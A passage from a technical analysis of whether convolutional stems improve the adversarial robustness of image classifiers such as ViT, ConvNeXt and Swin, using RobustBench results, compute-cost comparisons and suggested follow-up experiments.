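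| Swin-L, Chang Liu and colleagues | 4×4 patches | windowed attention | 197M | ImageNet-1k | 384 million | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, Chang Liu and colleagues | 4×4 patches | convolution | 198M | ImageNet-1k | 384 million | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues | convolutional | convolution | 198M | ImageNet-1k | 128 million | 57.7% |
| Swin-B, Chang Liu and colleagues | 4×4 patches | windowed attention | 88M | ImageNet-1k | 384 million | 56.2% |
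| ConvNeXt-B, Singh and colleagues | convolutional | convolution | 89M | ImageNet-1k | 320 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | convolutional | attention | 87M | ImageNet-1k | 320 million | 54.7% |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | convolutional | hybrid | 104M | ImageNet-1k | 141 million | 47.6% |

The four most robust networks here all have patch stems, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the stem. The two ConvNeXt-L models come closest to a fair comparison. The patch-stem version leads by 0.8 points, but it processed three times as many images in adversarial training, and only the convolutional-stem version started from clean weights. Wang's comparison also has no ℓ2 or ℓ1 results for the patch-stem ConvNeXt-L, and a convolutional stem has helped ConvNeXt most against unseen attacks like these.

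Comparing two entries with the same trunk can mislead even more. RobustBench lists a patch-stem ViT-B by Mo and colleagues at 34.4%, 20.3 points below the convolutional-stem ViT-B, but Singh and colleagues' matched pair differs by only 2.6 points. Differences in training recipe can easily produce such a gap. Mo and colleagues' Swin-B is 17.9 points below Chang Liu and colleagues' Swin-B, which has the same stem and trunk.

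Measured robustness also depends on the test images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give AutoAttack results on 1,000 images for two of these networks. Swin-L scores 62.3% on those images and 59.6% on RobustBench's 5,000, while ConvNeXt-L scores 60.1% and 58.5%. Results from different test sets therefore cannot show which design is more robust when the scores differ by only a point or two.

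Reznik and colleagues also generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L each matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance. A second measure, which accounted for confidence, found weak agreement for the two convolutional networks, but neither kind of trunk categorized these images as people do.

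In Bunzel's comparison of clean accuracy, the robust model closest to the median ordinary ImageNet classifier is MixedNUTS, which combines a ConvNeXtV2-L with a Swin-L. Bunzel misidentifies it as a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem. The reported gap is 1.02 points and the median is 82.50%, so the model must score 81.48%. In RobustBench, this is the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS, while the ConvNeXt-B scores 75.9%.

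### What it costs to leave public weights behind

Public clean weights mostly assume patch stems, so changing the stem costs 100 more epochs of clean training for a small network and 50 for a larger one. Each takes a third of the compute of an adversarial epoch with two attack steps. The table compares this cost with the gain in the matched pairs of Singh and colleagues:

| Network | Adversarial epochs | Extra cost of clean training | ℓ∞ gain | ℓ2 gain |
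|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 300 | 11% | +4.1 | +12.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 11% | +0.9 | +10.4 |
| ViT-B | 50 | 33% | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 | 33% | +0.04 | +1.5 |

The extra training is clearly worthwhile for ViT-S, but for ConvNeXt-T it is worthwhile only if unseen attacks matter. It barely helps ConvNeXt-B under ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 gain for that model is too small to trust from a single pair of runs.

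The choice is less clear for ViT-B. The compute used for the 50 clean epochs could instead train the patch-stem model for about 17 more adversarial epochs. Those are unlikely to add 2.6 points, since Rebuffi and colleagues' patch-stem ViT-B was only 3.5 points better after 300 epochs than Singh and colleagues' was after 50. The convolutional stem is probably the better use of compute in a short run. In a 250-epoch run, the clean stage adds only about 7% to the compute, but the stem's advantage may shrink to less than a point.

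This drawback disappears when training starts from random weights, as AdvXL's does. A convolutional stem then adds only its own operations, which are negligible in a billion-parameter ViT. However, the usual convolutional stem for ViTs does not fit ViT-g/14, because its four stride-2 convolutions turn a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid, while the model's 14×14-pixel patches produce a 16×16 grid. Enlarging the input to 256×256 would restore the 16×16 grid, and the stem would then add about 0.5 billion operations to the network's roughly 260 billion, or 0.2%.

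The convolutional stem could be tested at larger scale by repeating Wang's ViT-L/16 run on ImageNet-21k with that stem. The original run used about 1/37 of the compute of the billion-parameter ViT-g/14, and the usual version of the stem fits ViT-L/16 without changes. The two runs would form a matched pair with roughly 300 million parameters and ten times as many distinct images as ImageNet-1k. If the gain were well under a point, there would be little reason to try the stem in a larger ViT for ℓ∞ robustness.

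### Reusing robust networks for other tasks

Starting from a robust network that already has a convolutional stem avoids the clean stage. Croce, Singh and Hein reuse such networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

Robust CLIP image encoders usually start from public CLIP weights. *Robust CLIP*, for example, adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder without labels. Fine-tuning keeps the original stem, so an encoder that began with a patch stem still has one. Replacing the stem would also be riskier than in an ImageNet classifier. CLIP is useful because it has learned from a huge variety of captioned images, and 50 epochs on ImageNet's 1,000 classes could erase some of that knowledge while the new stem trains.

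It is unclear whether a convolutional stem improves robustness in either use. Testing this on segmentation would take less compute, by fine-tuning the patch-stem and convolutional-stem versions of a robust ConvNeXt-T in the same way. The test should include ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, because as classifiers the two versions differ by less than a point under ℓ∞ attacks.
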